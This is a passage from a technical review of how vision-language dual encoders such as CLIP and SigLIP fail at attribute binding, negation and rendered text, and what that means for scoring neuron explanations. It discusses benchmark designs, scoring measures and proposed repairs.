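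Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) try to separate binding from simple recognition in *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*. They break a long caption into short statements, such as "there is a sofa in the image", and compare whether a model rejects every altered version of the full caption with whether it rejects the same alterations in the short statements. Models did worse with the full caption, but this accounted for only part of their decline as captions grew longer. The rest came from poorer recognition of the parts. However, the alterations insert things missing from the image's annotations, so a bag-of-words scorer could pass this test too. Gandhi and colleagues also found SugarCrepe's full cleaning procedure impractical for a test of this size, and used a language model to check that the false captions were about as predictable as the true ones.

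ARO and SugarCrepe hold the image fixed and vary the text, but scoring an explanation means comparing images against a fixed text. A test of scorers therefore needs at least two images per item.

### One change in a fixed scene

BiVLC, which Miranda and colleagues introduced in 2024, restored the second image by generating a picture for each false caption. But its two pictures, like Winoground's, can differ in every part. Delisle and Perona found that about 97 per cent of pixels changed within a pair in Winoground, BiVLC and three other tests. If the whole scene changes, a model may match captions to images using clues unrelated to the intended difference.

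The CompoSET test starts with 80 realistic generated scenes, each containing about 20 recognisable objects. An image model redraws each scene with one thing changed and the rest kept the same, such as turning a red metal tin blue, and the caption is changed to match. One of the test's two authors reviewed all 2,287 attempts and discarded 511, which left 1,776 items, an average of 22 edits per scene. An edit changes 8 per cent of the pixels on average. In a check of 300 pairs, only two contained an unintended change.

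Delisle and Perona tested 22 dual encoders, and all had group scores below the chance level of 16.7 per cent. SigLIP-2 SO400M/14 had the highest, at 13.9 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 12.4 to 15.5). The set included the two SigLIP models that Oikarinen and Weng used for neuron explanations. The one that helped to write the explanations scored 12.7 per cent, and the one used to rate them scored 13.5 per cent.

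| Model | CompoSET | Winoground | BiVLC | SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 50.0 |
| CLIP B/32 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 47.2 | 78.6 |
| SigLIP L/16-384 | 12.7 | 13.0 | 61.7 | 83.2 |
| SigLIP SO400M/14 | 13.5 | 12.2 | 60.0 | 83.6 |
| SigLIP-2 SO400M/14 | 13.9 | 15.2 | 49.5 | 84.3 |
| DreamLIP B/16 | 13.7 | 11.5 | 53.9 | 81.5 |

The best model on CompoSET scored 49.5 per cent on BiVLC. Delisle and Perona conclude that the progress reported on earlier tests is largely an artefact of how those tests were designed. The gap is too large to ignore, but CompoSET is also harder for a reason that has little to do with binding. A model has to detect one altered object among twenty, and may miss it. No model in Delisle and Perona's detailed results exceeded 3 per cent when the edit removed an object, or 6 per cent when it changed the number of objects. Those failures would lower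 the total score even of a model that matched every colour to the right object.

Comparing edits of the same property avoids some of this difficulty. When one object changed colour, the 22 models scored between 17.2 and 52.4 per cent. When two objects swapped colours, so that the same two colours appeared in both pictures and both captions, 21 of the 22 scored 5.8 per cent or less. The exception was DreamLIP, which was trained on long, detailed captions and scored 18.6 per cent. Scores for materials followed the same pattern but were lower, at most 16.4 per cent for a change and 4.3 per cent for a swap.

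Most models scored two or three points lower when the caption was a sentence describing the surroundings than when it was a phrase of about four words, even though the edited words were the same. This matters less for scoring explanations of units, which are usually short.

Delisle and Perona also tested models that process images and text together, on a subset of 200 items. They asked each model to choose between two options at a time, with four choices per item. They asked each question twice, reversing the options the second time, because some models favoured one position. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, chose the correct image 76.5 per cent of the time when it came first and 30.0 per cent when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 42.5 per cent of items, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 13.0 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 12.0 per cent.

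A model guessing by four independent coin tosses would get all four right once in 16 attempts. The chance level for these models is therefore 6.25 per cent rather than 1/6, so the two weaker models were probably above chance. None of the three is among the strongest models of late 2026, so 42.5 per cent is not an upper limit for this approach.

### How a scorer falls below chance

A scorer that favours neither pairing can score exactly 0, so the very low scores on exchanged colours don't establish Delisle and Perona's conclusion that the models "systematically prefer the wrong assignment rather than guess".

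Suppose the similarity of image i to caption j is the sum of a term for the image and a term for the caption:

sᵢⱼ = uᵢ + vⱼ

Some images are then closer to all captions, and some captions are closer to all images, but nothing in the formula connects a particular image to a particular caption. The text score requires two things:

s₁₁ > s₁₂, which means v₁ > v₂

s₂₂ > s₂₁, which means v₂ > v₁

These can't both be true, so the scorer fails every item. It also fails every item on the image score, which requires both u₁ > u₂ and u₂ > u₁. The group score is therefore 0 per cent, below the 16.7 per cent that random scores would give.

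A pure bag-of-words scorer is a case of this. If two captions contain the same words, it gives them the same similarity to any image, so v₁ = v₂. Delisle and Perona write that such a scorer would be at chance on exchanged colours, but it would score 0. Small random errors would break the ties without raising the score much, because if image 1 is clearly closer to the shared words than image 2, the scorer will still match both captions to image 1. Scores between 0 and 5.8 per cent are about what we should expect from a model that is hardly sensitive to the exchange.

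Delisle and Perona found a real example of this in What's Up, an earlier test of spatial relations between two objects. CLIP B/32 picked the right caption for 92 per cent of images with one object on another, but for only 22 per cent of those with one object under another. It gave "on" a higher similarity in most cases. Across all the relations, it averaged 51 per cent correct, but its group score was 1.2 per cent. Here Delisle and Perona do attribute the low group score to a fixed bias towards certain words.

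Any four similarities can be split into such biases and a remainder. Define

p = (s₁₁ + s₁₂ − s₂₁ − s₂₂) / 4

q = (s₁₁ + s₂₁ − s₁₂ − s₂₂) / 4

r = (s₁₁ + s₂₂ − s₁₂ − s₂₁) / 4

Here p is the bias towards one image, q is the bias towards one caption, and r is how much the scorer favours the correct pairing. The differences in the text score are s₁₁ − s₁₂ = 2(r + q) and s₂₂ − s₂₁ = 2(r − q), and both are positive only if r > |q|. By the same steps, the image score requires r > |p|. An item passes the group score only if r is larger than both |p| and |q|.

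The chance level can also be derived this way. If the four similarities are independent draws from one normal distribution, then p, q and r are independent and equally spread. Of the three, r has the largest absolute value one time in three, and it is positive in half of those cases, so the chance level is 1/6, or 16.7 per cent. This figure therefore assumes that the biases are typically no larger than the signal. In a dual encoder they may be much larger, and the group score can then be near zero even if r is nearly always positive.

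All 22 models did better on CompoSET's image score than on its text score. The best image score was 29.6 per cent and the best text score was 24.5 per cent, where chance is 25 per cent for each. In the formulas, r exceeded the image bias more often than it exceeded the caption bias.

### GroupMatch and test-time matching

Zhu and colleagues had already argued in 2025 that the group score hides ability. They proposed a measure called GroupMatch, which compares whole pairings. With two images and two captions, an item passes if

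s₁₁ + s₂₂ > s₁₂ + s₂₁

This is the condition r > 0. The biases cancel because each sum includes each image and each caption once. With random similarities, each pairing has the larger sum half the time, so the chance level is 1/2. With k images and k captions, there are k! possible pairings, so the chance level is 1/k!. The group score's chance level is (k − 1)!/(2k − 1)!, which falls much faster as k grows. For k = 3, it is 1/60, compared with 1/6 for GroupMatch.

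To see how the two measures differ, suppose image 1 shows a red tin and a blue bottle, and image 2 shows a blue tin and a red bottle. Captions 1 and 2 describe images 1 and 2, respectively.

| Scorer | s₁₁ | s₁₂ | s₂₁ | s₂₂ | Correct sum | Wrong sum | Group score | GroupMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biases only | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.55 | Fail | Tie |
| Weak binding | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.55 | Fail | Pass |
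| Strong binding | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.53 | Pass | Pass |
| Reversed binding | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.59 | Fail | Fail |

The group score doesn't distinguish weak binding from reversed binding, but GroupMatch does. Real models' scores change a lot when GroupMatch replaces the group score. The table below includes ColorSwap, which tests colour words and their order. The last column shows the results after a further step of training.

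| Model and test | Group score | GroupMatch | After test-time matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B16, Winoground | 7.25 | 60.00 | 65.44 |
| SigLIP-B16, Winoground | 10.25 | 67.00 | 72.50 |
| SigLIP-L16, Winoground | 13.00 | 69.50 | 72.75 |
| GPT-4.1, Winoground | 69.75 | 91.38 | Not run |
| CLIP-B16, ColorSwap | 12.00 | 77.67 | 85.75 |
| SigLIP-B16, ColorSwap | 30.33 | 88.00 | 94.25 |

A model that usually gave the higher score to the wrong pairing would fall below 50 per cent on GroupMatch. SigLIP-B16's group score on Winoground was below chance, yet it gave the higher score to the correct pairing on two thirds of the items. This is direct evidence that a low group score need not come from reversed binding. For CompoSET's exchanged colours, r could still be negative more often than positive. The ColorSwap results make that less likely, but the pictures in that test differ in much more than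 the colours.

The hidden ability is smaller than the jump from 10 to 67 suggests, because the chance level also rises from 16.7 to 50. CLIP-B16's 60 per cent on Winoground is only ten points above chance, although with 400 items it is very unlikely to be luck. Zhu and colleagues also say that GPT-4.1, with 91.38, is the first model to surpass the human figure of 85.5, but that human figure is a group score. Every item that passes the group score also passes GroupMatch, so people would score at least 85.5 on GroupMatch and probably more.

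Zhu and colleagues reply that success on GroupMatch can be turned into success on the group score. They train the model on the pairing with the larger sum until all four comparisons agree. This works, but it would also raise a random scorer's group score from 1/6 to 1/2. The method relies on each caption belonging to exactly one of the two images, information the model doesn't have under the original group score.

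Their full method, test-time matching, repeats this training without any correct labels:

1. The model computes the sum for each possible pairing in every item.
2. The method keeps the items where the best pairing leads by a wide margin, usually 15 to 30 per cent of them at first.
3. The model trains on those pairings as if they were correct.
4. The method lowers the required margin and repeats the process, typically for ten rounds, until it covers nearly all the items.

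The method improved on GroupMatch alone by 3 to 8 points for the models in the table. It also helped on the usual versions of SugarCrepe and What's Up, which pair one image with several captions. GroupMatch and the group score are identical there, so those gains can't come from a change of measure. On one version of What's Up, accuracy rose by 85.7 per cent of its starting value.

Zhu and colleagues also removed the grouping and matched all of Winoground's 800 images to its 800 captions at once. SigLIP-B16 matched 44 per cent of them correctly. Chance would be about one in 800, but most of the other captions describe different scenes, so the model could get a good part of this result just by recognising the right objects.

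### Which measure fits an explanation

Scoring a single explanation means comparing one text with many images. The caption's own bias, v, is the same for every image, so it can't change their order or affect an AUROC. It can slightly affect the correlation that Oikarinen and Weng use, because it shifts the similarities along the sigmoid curve. The image bias does change the order. The image score is therefore the closest of these measures to this task, since it compares images for a fixed caption. The full group score is too strict, because it also fails a scorer for caption biases that matter little here. GroupMatch is too lenient, because it cancels an image bias that stays in the explanation's score.

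In the invented example of a scorer with weak binding, the correct explanation for a unit that activates on image 1 but not on image 2 is "a red tin next to a blue bottle". Its similarities to the two images are 0.31 and 0.27, and those of the wrong explanation, "a blue tin next to a red bottle", are 0.28 and 0.26. Both explanations rank image 1 first, so both get an AUROC of 1. If the unit activates on image 2 instead, both get 0, even though the second explanation is now correct. This item passes GroupMatch, although the two explanations have the same AUROC in either case.

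GroupMatch is more useful for choosing between rival explanations. In the first case, the correct explanation separates the images by 0.04 and the wrong one by 0.02. The difference between these gaps is

(s₁₁ − s₂₁) − (s₁₂ − s₂₂) = s₁₁ + s₂₂ − s₁₂ − s₂₁

which is the quantity that GroupMatch tests. A researcher who compares the size of the gaps, averaged over many images, could therefore pick the better explanation even with a scorer that fails the group score. The image biases affect both explanations equally and cancel in the comparison.

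This comparison requires a rival text that attaches the same words to different things, and a test set with images of both arrangements. A researcher who has only "a red tin next to a blue bottle" and its score has no second score to subtract. Test-time matching doesn't solve this, because it assumes that each text belongs to exactly one image, but several explanations can be true of the same photograph, and many photographs in a test set will fit none of them.

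## Where the binding is lost, and which explanations suffer

The quantity that GroupMatch tests also shows where binding can go missing. A dual encoder compares vectors of length 1, so each similarity is the dot product of an image vector i and a text vector t. The amount r by which a scorer favours the correct pairing is then

r = ¼ (i₁ − i₂) · (t₁ − t₂)

This is zero if the image encoder gives both pictures the same vector, if the text encoder gives both captions the same vector, or if each encoder separates its pair but the two differences are at right angles. Researchers disagree about which of these happens in CLIP and SigLIP. This matters for scoring explanations because a researcher could correct a mismatch of directions without retraining either encoder, but could not restore a missing difference.

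### Phrases as sums of words

Suppose a text encoder simply adds up one vector per word, and each of four words has its own coordinate:

red = (1, 0, 0, 0), blue = (0, 1, 0, 0), cube = (0, 0, 1, 0), ball = (0, 0, 0, 1)

"Red cube, blue ball" and "blue cube, red ball" then both have the vector (1, 1, 1, 1). The difference t₁ − t₂ is zero, so r is zero whatever the pictures show.

Real text encoders come fairly close to this. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested 5,000 pairs of nouns by comparing, for example, the vector for "a photo of a bird, swamp" with the sum of the vectors for "a photo of a bird" and "a photo of a swamp". The average cosine was between 0.85 and 0.93 for five CLIP and SigLIP 2 encoders. It was 0.99 for Word2Vec, an older method with one fixed vector per word, and 0.79 for BERT, a language model that adjusts each word's vector to its context.

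These cosines are weaker evidence than they look. The two single-noun prompts share most of their wording, and their average cosine c with each other was 0.61 to 0.75 in the CLIP and SigLIP 2 encoders. The cosine between either prompt and the sum of both is √((1 + c)/2), or about 0.90 to 0.94, so "A photo of a bird" alone is about as close to the sum as the full phrase is. The test also used pairs of nouns without colours, so it didn't check whether the encoders attach a colour to the wrong object.

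In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) tested whether the vector for a scene with two objects is the sum of a vector for each object. They estimated the vector for an object, such as "red cube", by averaging over many scenes that contain it. These sums accounted for 90 per cent of the variance in CLIP's text vectors, and 75 per cent in its image vectors for pictures of coloured animals. But a sum of whole objects can still preserve binding. Swapping the two objects' colours leaves the sum unchanged only if the vector for "red cube" is just "red" plus "cube", with nothing that depends on the combination.

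An encoder can record which colour belongs to which shape by multiplying the two. If red and cube count as +1 and blue and ball as −1, the product is +1 for a red cube or a blue ball and −1 for a blue cube or a red ball. If the encoder adds up the products in each caption, multiplies the total by 0.15 and stores it as a fifth coordinate, the captions become (1, 1, 1, 1, 0.3) and (1, 1, 1, 1, −0.3). Their cosine is 0.956, so they are close but no longer identical.

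Deployed models look much like this. Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, measured the distance between captions with swapped colours in 18 text encoders, including versions of CLIP and SigLIP. The average distances ranged from 0.20 to 0.32, or cosines of roughly 0.98 to 0.95, so the text encoders preserve the difference but make it small.

### What training rewards

One account blames the training task, in which a model seldom meets two captions with the same words in a different arrangement. Lo calculates how little binding is worth there, using a simplified loss with one wrong caption per image. Take any scorer and replace its scores with their average over all captions that contain the same words. This turns it into a bag-of-words scorer, and its loss rises by at most

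(π + π′) · log 2 + a small remainder

where π is the share of wrong captions that are deliberate swaps, and π′ is the share that happen to contain the same words as the true one. The remainder is small if the other wrong captions are easy to reject. If one wrong caption in 10,000 has the same words, binding lowers the loss by at most 0.00007 plus the remainder. A model that binds is still the best possible one, but a model that doesn't is almost as good. Even exactly reversed binding costs little, because it too is penalised only on the rare swaps.

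Adding such captions to the training data helps less than one might expect. In *Concrete Jungle* (2026), Im, Madhwal and Gupta gave every image-caption pair a closely altered counterpart, known as a hard negative. In batches of 1,024 pairs, the easy mismatches still accounted for at least 72 per cent of the gradient, the signal that adjusts the model's weights.

An experiment at Samsung also supports this account. In *No Hard Negatives Required*, Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) point out that a long caption usually contains enough distinctive words to identify its image. A short phrase such as "a red couch" is harder to match to its image, because other images in the batch may well contain a couch and something red. They fine-tuned SigLIP to match each image with the noun phrases from its caption as well as with the whole caption. Its average on SugarCrepe rose to 85.3 per cent, compared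 with 81.7 for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

### Lost in pooling or in the match

The training account explains why binding is weak but not where it disappears. Pham and colleagues write that pooling, the step that condenses the vectors for all the patches of an image, or all the words of a text, into one, causes a "complete loss of associations between attributes and nouns". To counter this, they added a second training loss that uses each noun phrase to select the relevant patches before pooling. It raised the SugarCrepe average by only another 0.3 points, to 85.6. The finished model still pools everything into one vector, so pooling can't have kept the original model from doing better.

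The claim of a complete loss also conflicts with evidence from the pooled vectors. In *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2026) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a weighted sum of a vector's entries. Each probe predicted the colour of one kind of object, such as the cube or the sphere. The test scenes contained only colour-object combinations absent from training. For generated scenes with two simple shapes, the probes were right 96 per cent of the time from image vectors and 100 per cent from text vectors. Guessing among the eight colours would be right about 12 per cent of the time. CLIP's own similarity scores favoured the correct caption over the swapped one in only 56 per cent of cases.

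Fifty per cent is a more demanding baseline than 12, because a probe that detects both colours in a scene would be right half the time if it picked one at random for the cube. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to recognise properties without linking them to objects, and probes reached 66 per cent on these encoders' image vectors and 85 per cent on their text vectors. Text vectors evidently keep some binding information even when training doesn't reward it, so a successful probe doesn't show that CLIP uses this information.

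Their second experiment gets around this problem. They kept both encoders fixed and multiplied every text vector by a single matrix, which they trained using swapped captions as wrong answers. On three sets of generated scenes, accuracy rose from 50–58 per cent to 94–97 per cent. No matrix could do this if the two captions had the same vector. The vectors from both encoders must have contained the binding, in directions that the similarity didn't compare.

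For example, suppose that in the small vectors from before, the text encoder stores the binding in the fifth coordinate and the image encoder stores it in a sixth.

| Input | Vector |
|---|---|
| Text, "red cube, blue ball" | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0.3, 0) |
| Text, "blue cube, red ball" | (1, 1, 1, 1, −0.3, 0) |
| Image of a red cube and a blue ball | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0.3) |
| Image of a blue cube and a red ball | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −0.3) |

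All four image-text pairs have a cosine similarity of 4/4.09, or 0.978, although a probe could recover the binding from any of the vectors. Applying a matrix that moves the text vector's fifth coordinate to the sixth position raises the similarity of the correct pairs to 1 and lowers that of the wrong pairs to 0.956.

The matrix helped less on photographs, raising accuracy on SugarCrepe's swapped captions from 62 to 74 per cent. Image vectors also lose some of the binding as scenes contain more objects. Probe accuracy fell from about 90 per cent with two objects to about 60 with many, while for text it stayed above 80. A mismatch between encoders is therefore a good explanation for simple scenes, but only a partial one for the cluttered photographs in a typical test set.

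### Comparing parts instead of wholes

Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, blame the comparison of two global vectors. They left the encoders unchanged and computed the similarity in four steps:

1. Cut the image into many overlapping crops.
2. Split the caption into phrases, such as "black cat" and "white dog", and keep the full caption as well.
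3. Find the crop most similar to each of these texts.
4. Average the similarities of these best matches.

Five models were tested on generated scenes in which two objects had swapped a property or a quantity. Average group scores were between 1 and 9 per cent with global vectors and between 25 and 56 per cent with crops, though the gains were very uneven.

| Group score | CLIP, global | CLIP, crops | SigLIP 2, global | SigLIP 2, crops |
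|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1.5 | 76.5 | 3.7 | 94.9 |
| Material | 0.7 | 15.7 | 1.5 | 68.3 |
| Quantity | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 20.2 |
| Size | 0.2 | 4.7 | 9.6 | 7.1 |

This doesn't quite isolate the comparison, because cropping changes the image vectors too. In a crop that shows only a black cat, the cat is the only object that "black" could describe. The experiment shows that the encoders recognise single objects with their colours, but they could still lose the binding in the vector for the full scene. Cropping probably helps little with size because it removes the other objects that would show how large something is.

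Miranda and colleagues also trained a small network to match the vectors for individual patches and words, and this improved results on kinds of image it had not seen in training. The same network gave no improvement when it received only the two global vectors. That is hard to reconcile with Koishigarina and colleagues, whose single matrix worked on global vectors. One difference is that Koishigarina and colleagues got their best results by training and testing on the same kind of scene. Another possible reason is that CLIP's way of combining colour and shape varies from one combination to the next, as Uselis and colleagues found, so a correction that works for some objects may not work for others.

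### Whether one space can hold it all

If a geometric limit causes the failure, neither better training nor a matrix can remove it. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that no set of unit vectors compared by cosine can represent the basic contents of images and also represent attribute binding, spatial relations or negation. For attributes, their proof relies on four assumptions:

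- A picture of two objects is more similar to the name of each than to the name of any absent object.
- Pictures of the same object with different attributes are more similar to each other than to a picture of a different object.
- The vector for a two-object picture lies where it is most similar to both objects and least similar to all others. If the vectors of all objects roughly cancel out, this position is the sum of the two objects' vectors, scaled to length 1.
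- An attribute shifts the vector of every object in the same direction and by the same amount, apart from random noise.

It follows that a red cube with a blue ball has the same vector as a blue cube with a red ball, as in the example with four coordinates. But a user needs the model to satisfy only the first two assumptions. The third fixes one position of the many the first allows, and the fourth rules out any term that depends on the combination. Together, the third and fourth assume the additive structure that causes the problem.

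Lo keeps the first requirement, adds that each image must be closer to its own caption than to any other, including swapped ones, and proves that suitable vectors exist. Vectors with N dimensions can handle scenes of up to N/2 objects, or 256 for a version of CLIP with 512 dimensions. Uselis and colleagues trained small dual encoders from scratch on generated scenes. When the training data included enough combinations, these models could bind colours and shapes in combinations they had never seen, by multiplying properties much as the fifth coordinate above does. The theorem is best read as a limit on vectors that combine properties by adding them.

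Its treatment of negation has a similar weakness. The conditions force the vector for "not a dog" to be the exact opposite of the vector for "a dog". "Not a dog" and "not a cat" are then exactly as similar as "a dog" and "a cat". Kang and colleagues require them to be more similar, since both are true of most things. But a scorer only compares texts with images, so it doesn't need this requirement.

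### Explanations in order of exposure

How much these weaknesses affect a score depends on what the explanation says. The results below come from different tests, so only large differences between rows are meaningful.

| Explanation | Invented example | Test | Score | Chance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single noun | "snowmobile" | SigLIP, one object replaced | 95.3 | 50 | Pham and colleagues |
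| Noun with a property | "red couch" | SigLIP, one property replaced | 86.7 | 50 | Pham and colleagues |
| Two nouns with properties | "red cube, blue ball" | SigLIP, properties swapped | 71.5 | 50 | Pham and colleagues |
| Relation | "dog under a table" | SigLIP, relation replaced | 70.3 | 50 | Pham and colleagues |
| Count | "three cups and two plates" | SigLIP 2, quantities swapped, group score | 3.1 | 16.7 | Miranda and colleagues |
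| A but not B | "dog but no ball" | SigLIP, NegBench | 26.3 | 25 | Kang and colleagues |

A single noun has nothing to bind, so these weaknesses hardly affect it. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) finds that dual encoders often give reliable evidence about individual items, and attributes failures on statements that combine them to the similarity rule. "Red couch" is at risk only if the test images include couches of other colours next to something red. The table may overstate how well these models handle relations. Kang and colleagues measured 26.0 per cent accuracy for SigLIP on What's Up, where guessing gives 25 per cent.

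NegBench is a 2025 test of negation by Kumail Alhamoud and colleagues. On its two image collections, Kang and colleagues measured scores of 38 to 42 per cent for two sizes of CLIP, and 26 and 30 per cent for SigLIP. SigLIP was barely above the chance level of 25 per cent, although it does better than CLIP on many other tests. Kang and colleagues also describe search engines built on CLIP that return yellow coats for the query "not a yellow coat".

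Long descriptions combine several of these risks. Gandhi and colleagues tested seven models that had to choose the true caption from five, and estimated that each additional attribute in the caption lowered accuracy on attributes by 2.4 to 4.1 points. Position also matters, because CLIP and SigLIP text encoders give more weight to early words. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) put copies of "This is a photo." in front of otherwise unchanged image descriptions, and retrieval got worse. A qualification at the end of an explanation, where writers usually put it, may therefore have little effect on the explanation's score.

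For features of language models, embedding scoring compares the explanation with passages of text, and the evidence is less direct. SugarCrepe++, an extension of SugarCrepe, includes a task without images in which an encoder must rate two correct captions as more similar than a correct one and a false one. When the false caption had swapped words, Pham and colleagues measured an accuracy of 27.4 per cent for the text encoder of CLIP B/32 and 34.7 per cent for SigLIP's. Word order is therefore a problem even without images. But these encoders were trained on image captions, unlike the search model that Paulo and colleagues used. None of these studies tests a search model of that kind on negation, so applying the NegBench figures to it would be a guess.

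One difficulty applies to any text encoder. "A red car and a blue dog" means the same as "a blue dog and a red car", but not the same as "a blue car and a red dog", even though all three contain the same words. As Lo notes, an encoder must use the grammar to place the first two close together and the third farther away.

### Which repairs transfer

Many researchers have tried to repair dual encoders with further training. SugarCrepe++ is a useful check on the results because its image task pairs each image with two correct captions, worded differently, and a false one. Both correct captions must score higher than the false one. Random guessing passes one item in three. Pham and colleagues ran all the models below, including their own, C²LIP, which is the SigLIP model they trained on noun phrases.

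| Model | Training | SugarCrepe, swaps | SugarCrepe++, swaps | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/32 | Original | 62.7 | 45.7 | 63.3 |
| NegCLIP | Hard negatives | 75.3 | 53.4 | 55.7 |
| CE-CLIP | Hard negatives | 74.9 | 34.3 | 40.4 |
| DAC-LLM | Dense captions and hard negatives | 74.6 | 32.2 | 51.1 |
| SigLIP B/16 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.7 | 49.8 | 75.9 |
| C²LIP | Noun phrases | 73.1 | 55.2 | 73.5 |

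CE-CLIP and DAC-LLM do well on SugarCrepe but score at chance when a correct paraphrase must also outscore the wrong caption. They seem to have learned which wordings to reject without getting much better at binding. NegCLIP kept part of its improvement but lost 7.6 points on ImageNet, which tests recognition of single objects. The improvement isn't worth that loss in a scorer if most explanations are single nouns. NegCLIP also did worse than CLIP B/32 on both parts of NegBench, and Gandhi and colleagues found that its accuracy on relations fell by about seven points with each added relation, compared with three for an ordinary CLIP model.

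Dense recaptioning, which replaces short web captions with detailed ones, has had mixed results. DreamLIP did best on CompoSET's exchanged colours. But scoring an explanation requires choosing the right image for a caption, and when Delisle and Perona tested DreamLIP on this, it scored 26.4 per cent across all kinds of edit, where chance is 25 per cent. C²LIP combines detailed captions with noun phrases and has the best balance in the table, though SugarCrepe and SugarCrepe++ don't test whether a model can choose between images.

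Another group of repairs keeps the encoders unchanged and changes how the scorer compares their outputs. Kang and colleagues compute the similarity of every word to every image patch and train a small network to score the resulting grid. This raised CLIP B/16 from 30.5 to 63.7 per cent on What's Up. The gains on NegBench's two image collections were smaller, from 41.5 to 48.6 per cent and from 37.9 to 49.0 per cent. *BindCLIP* (2026) also learns to match parts of the two inputs, and improves most on relations. Matching parts takes more storage and time, because a researcher using CLIP B/16 has to keep a vector for each of an image's 196 patches, instead of one for the whole image, and run the extra network for every image and explanation. *Where Compositionality Hides* (2026) needs only the global vectors, but its correction uses both candidate captions, so like GroupMatch it requires a rival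 explanation.

### No reward for precision

Until such repairs are in use, scoring with a dual encoder does little to reward precise explanations. Under a pure bag-of-words scorer, "red cube, blue ball" scores no higher than the list "red, blue, cube, ball". When an explanation involves negation, being precise can even lower its score.

Suppose a unit activates on dogs unless the picture also contains a ball. The test set has 100 images of a dog alone, 100 of a dog with a ball, and 100 of a cat. Suppose also that "dog", "ball" and "cat" each have their own coordinate in the embedding, and that the scorer ignores the words "but no" in the explanation "dog but no ball".

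| Image | Unit active | Similarity to "dog" | Similarity to "dog but no ball" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog alone | Yes | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Dog with ball | No | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Cat | No | 0.00 | 0.00 |

"Dog" ranks every activating image first and gets an AUROC of 1.0. The correct explanation ranks the dogs with balls first and gets 0.5, the same as an explanation unrelated to the unit. An explainer that keeps whichever text scores highest will drop the exception, and a person who reads "dog" will wrongly expect the unit to respond to the 100 pictures of a dog with a ball.

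## Words written inside the image

A photograph of a shop sign with the word "pizza" on it can have a high CLIP similarity to "pizza" even if the photograph contains no pizza. Writing visible inside an image is called rendered text. Unlike weak binding, rendered text affects even one-word explanations.

### Units that respond to a thing and to its name

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues found units in the first CLIP models that respond to a subject in almost any form. One responds to photographs of spiders, to Spider-Man in costume, to drawings of him, and to an image of the word "spider". Another responds to the colour yellow and to the written words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". By contrast, a unit that detects people in Inception v1, an older classifier trained without captions, hardly responds to text.

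A paper label can change how CLIP classifies an object. The Decoder reported that CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod. To measure the effect, Goh and colleagues pasted a word eight times onto each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, which changed about 8 per cent of the pixels. A classifier built on CLIP's image encoder labelled 95 per cent of the photographs "waste container" when the word was "trash", and 62 per cent "great white shark" when it was "shark".

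OpenAI also describes a unit that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". The explanation "piggy bank" would be incomplete, but a scorer that responds to writing in the same way might not penalise it.

### Why captions teach a model to read

If a caption repeats words printed in its image, CLIP can pick it out from the rest of the training batch by matching the letters. For example, the caption of a book cover usually gives the title and author, and few other captions in the batch will contain the same words. CLIP reads the words only in the sense that its image vector depends on what the letters spell.

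Captions that repeat text from the image are common. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran a text-recognition program on nearly 2 billion images from LAION-2B, a public collection of captioned web images, and found text in 54.6 per cent of them. About 15 per cent of caption words had an exact match in the image, and 30 per cent had at least an approximate match, allowing for the program's spelling errors. According to the paper's introduction, over 90 per cent of captions have at least one matching word, but the paper's counts give 33 per cent for all images, or 61 per cent for those with text.

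Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) got a similar result in *T-MARS* when they judged 500 LAION image-caption pairs by eye. Text in the image matched the caption in about 40 per cent of the pairs, and in 20.7 per cent it was the only part of the image that matched.

Lin and colleagues also trained small CLIP models on different selections of 3 million image-caption pairs. A ResNet-50 trained on images with text that the captions did not repeat was nearly as accurate on ImageNet as one trained on a random selection (19.3 per cent against 20.4 per cent). When every word of the caption also appeared in the image, accuracy fell to 1.2 per cent.

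One way to test how much existing models depend on writing in an image is to paint over it and compute the image's similarity to its caption again. With OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32, images containing text had an average similarity of 0.336 to their captions, which fell to 0.297 without the text. Painting over areas of the same shapes in random places lowered the average only to 0.326, so about three quarters of the drop came from losing the text.

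The loss multiplies each similarity by the scale t, which Radford and colleagues allowed to grow to 100. At that value, even the remaining difference of 0.029 multiplies the true caption's term by e^2.9, or about 18, relative to its competitors.

Text alone can give an image a high CLIP score. Lin and colleagues drew single words on blank backgrounds, and the average similarity between each picture and its word was 0.317. That is almost as high as the 0.322 average between LAION photographs without text and their captions, even though LAION includes only pairs that CLIP had already scored above 0.28.

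### How strong the effect is in later models

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tests dual encoders on 1,162 real photographs of everyday objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock with the word "taxi". The photographs include 660 objects and 206 words. Two more versions of each photograph either cover the writing with the colour of the note or replace it with typed text. A dual encoder is correct if it rates the image as more similar to the object's name than to the written word. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and a lower score means the model usually chooses the written word.

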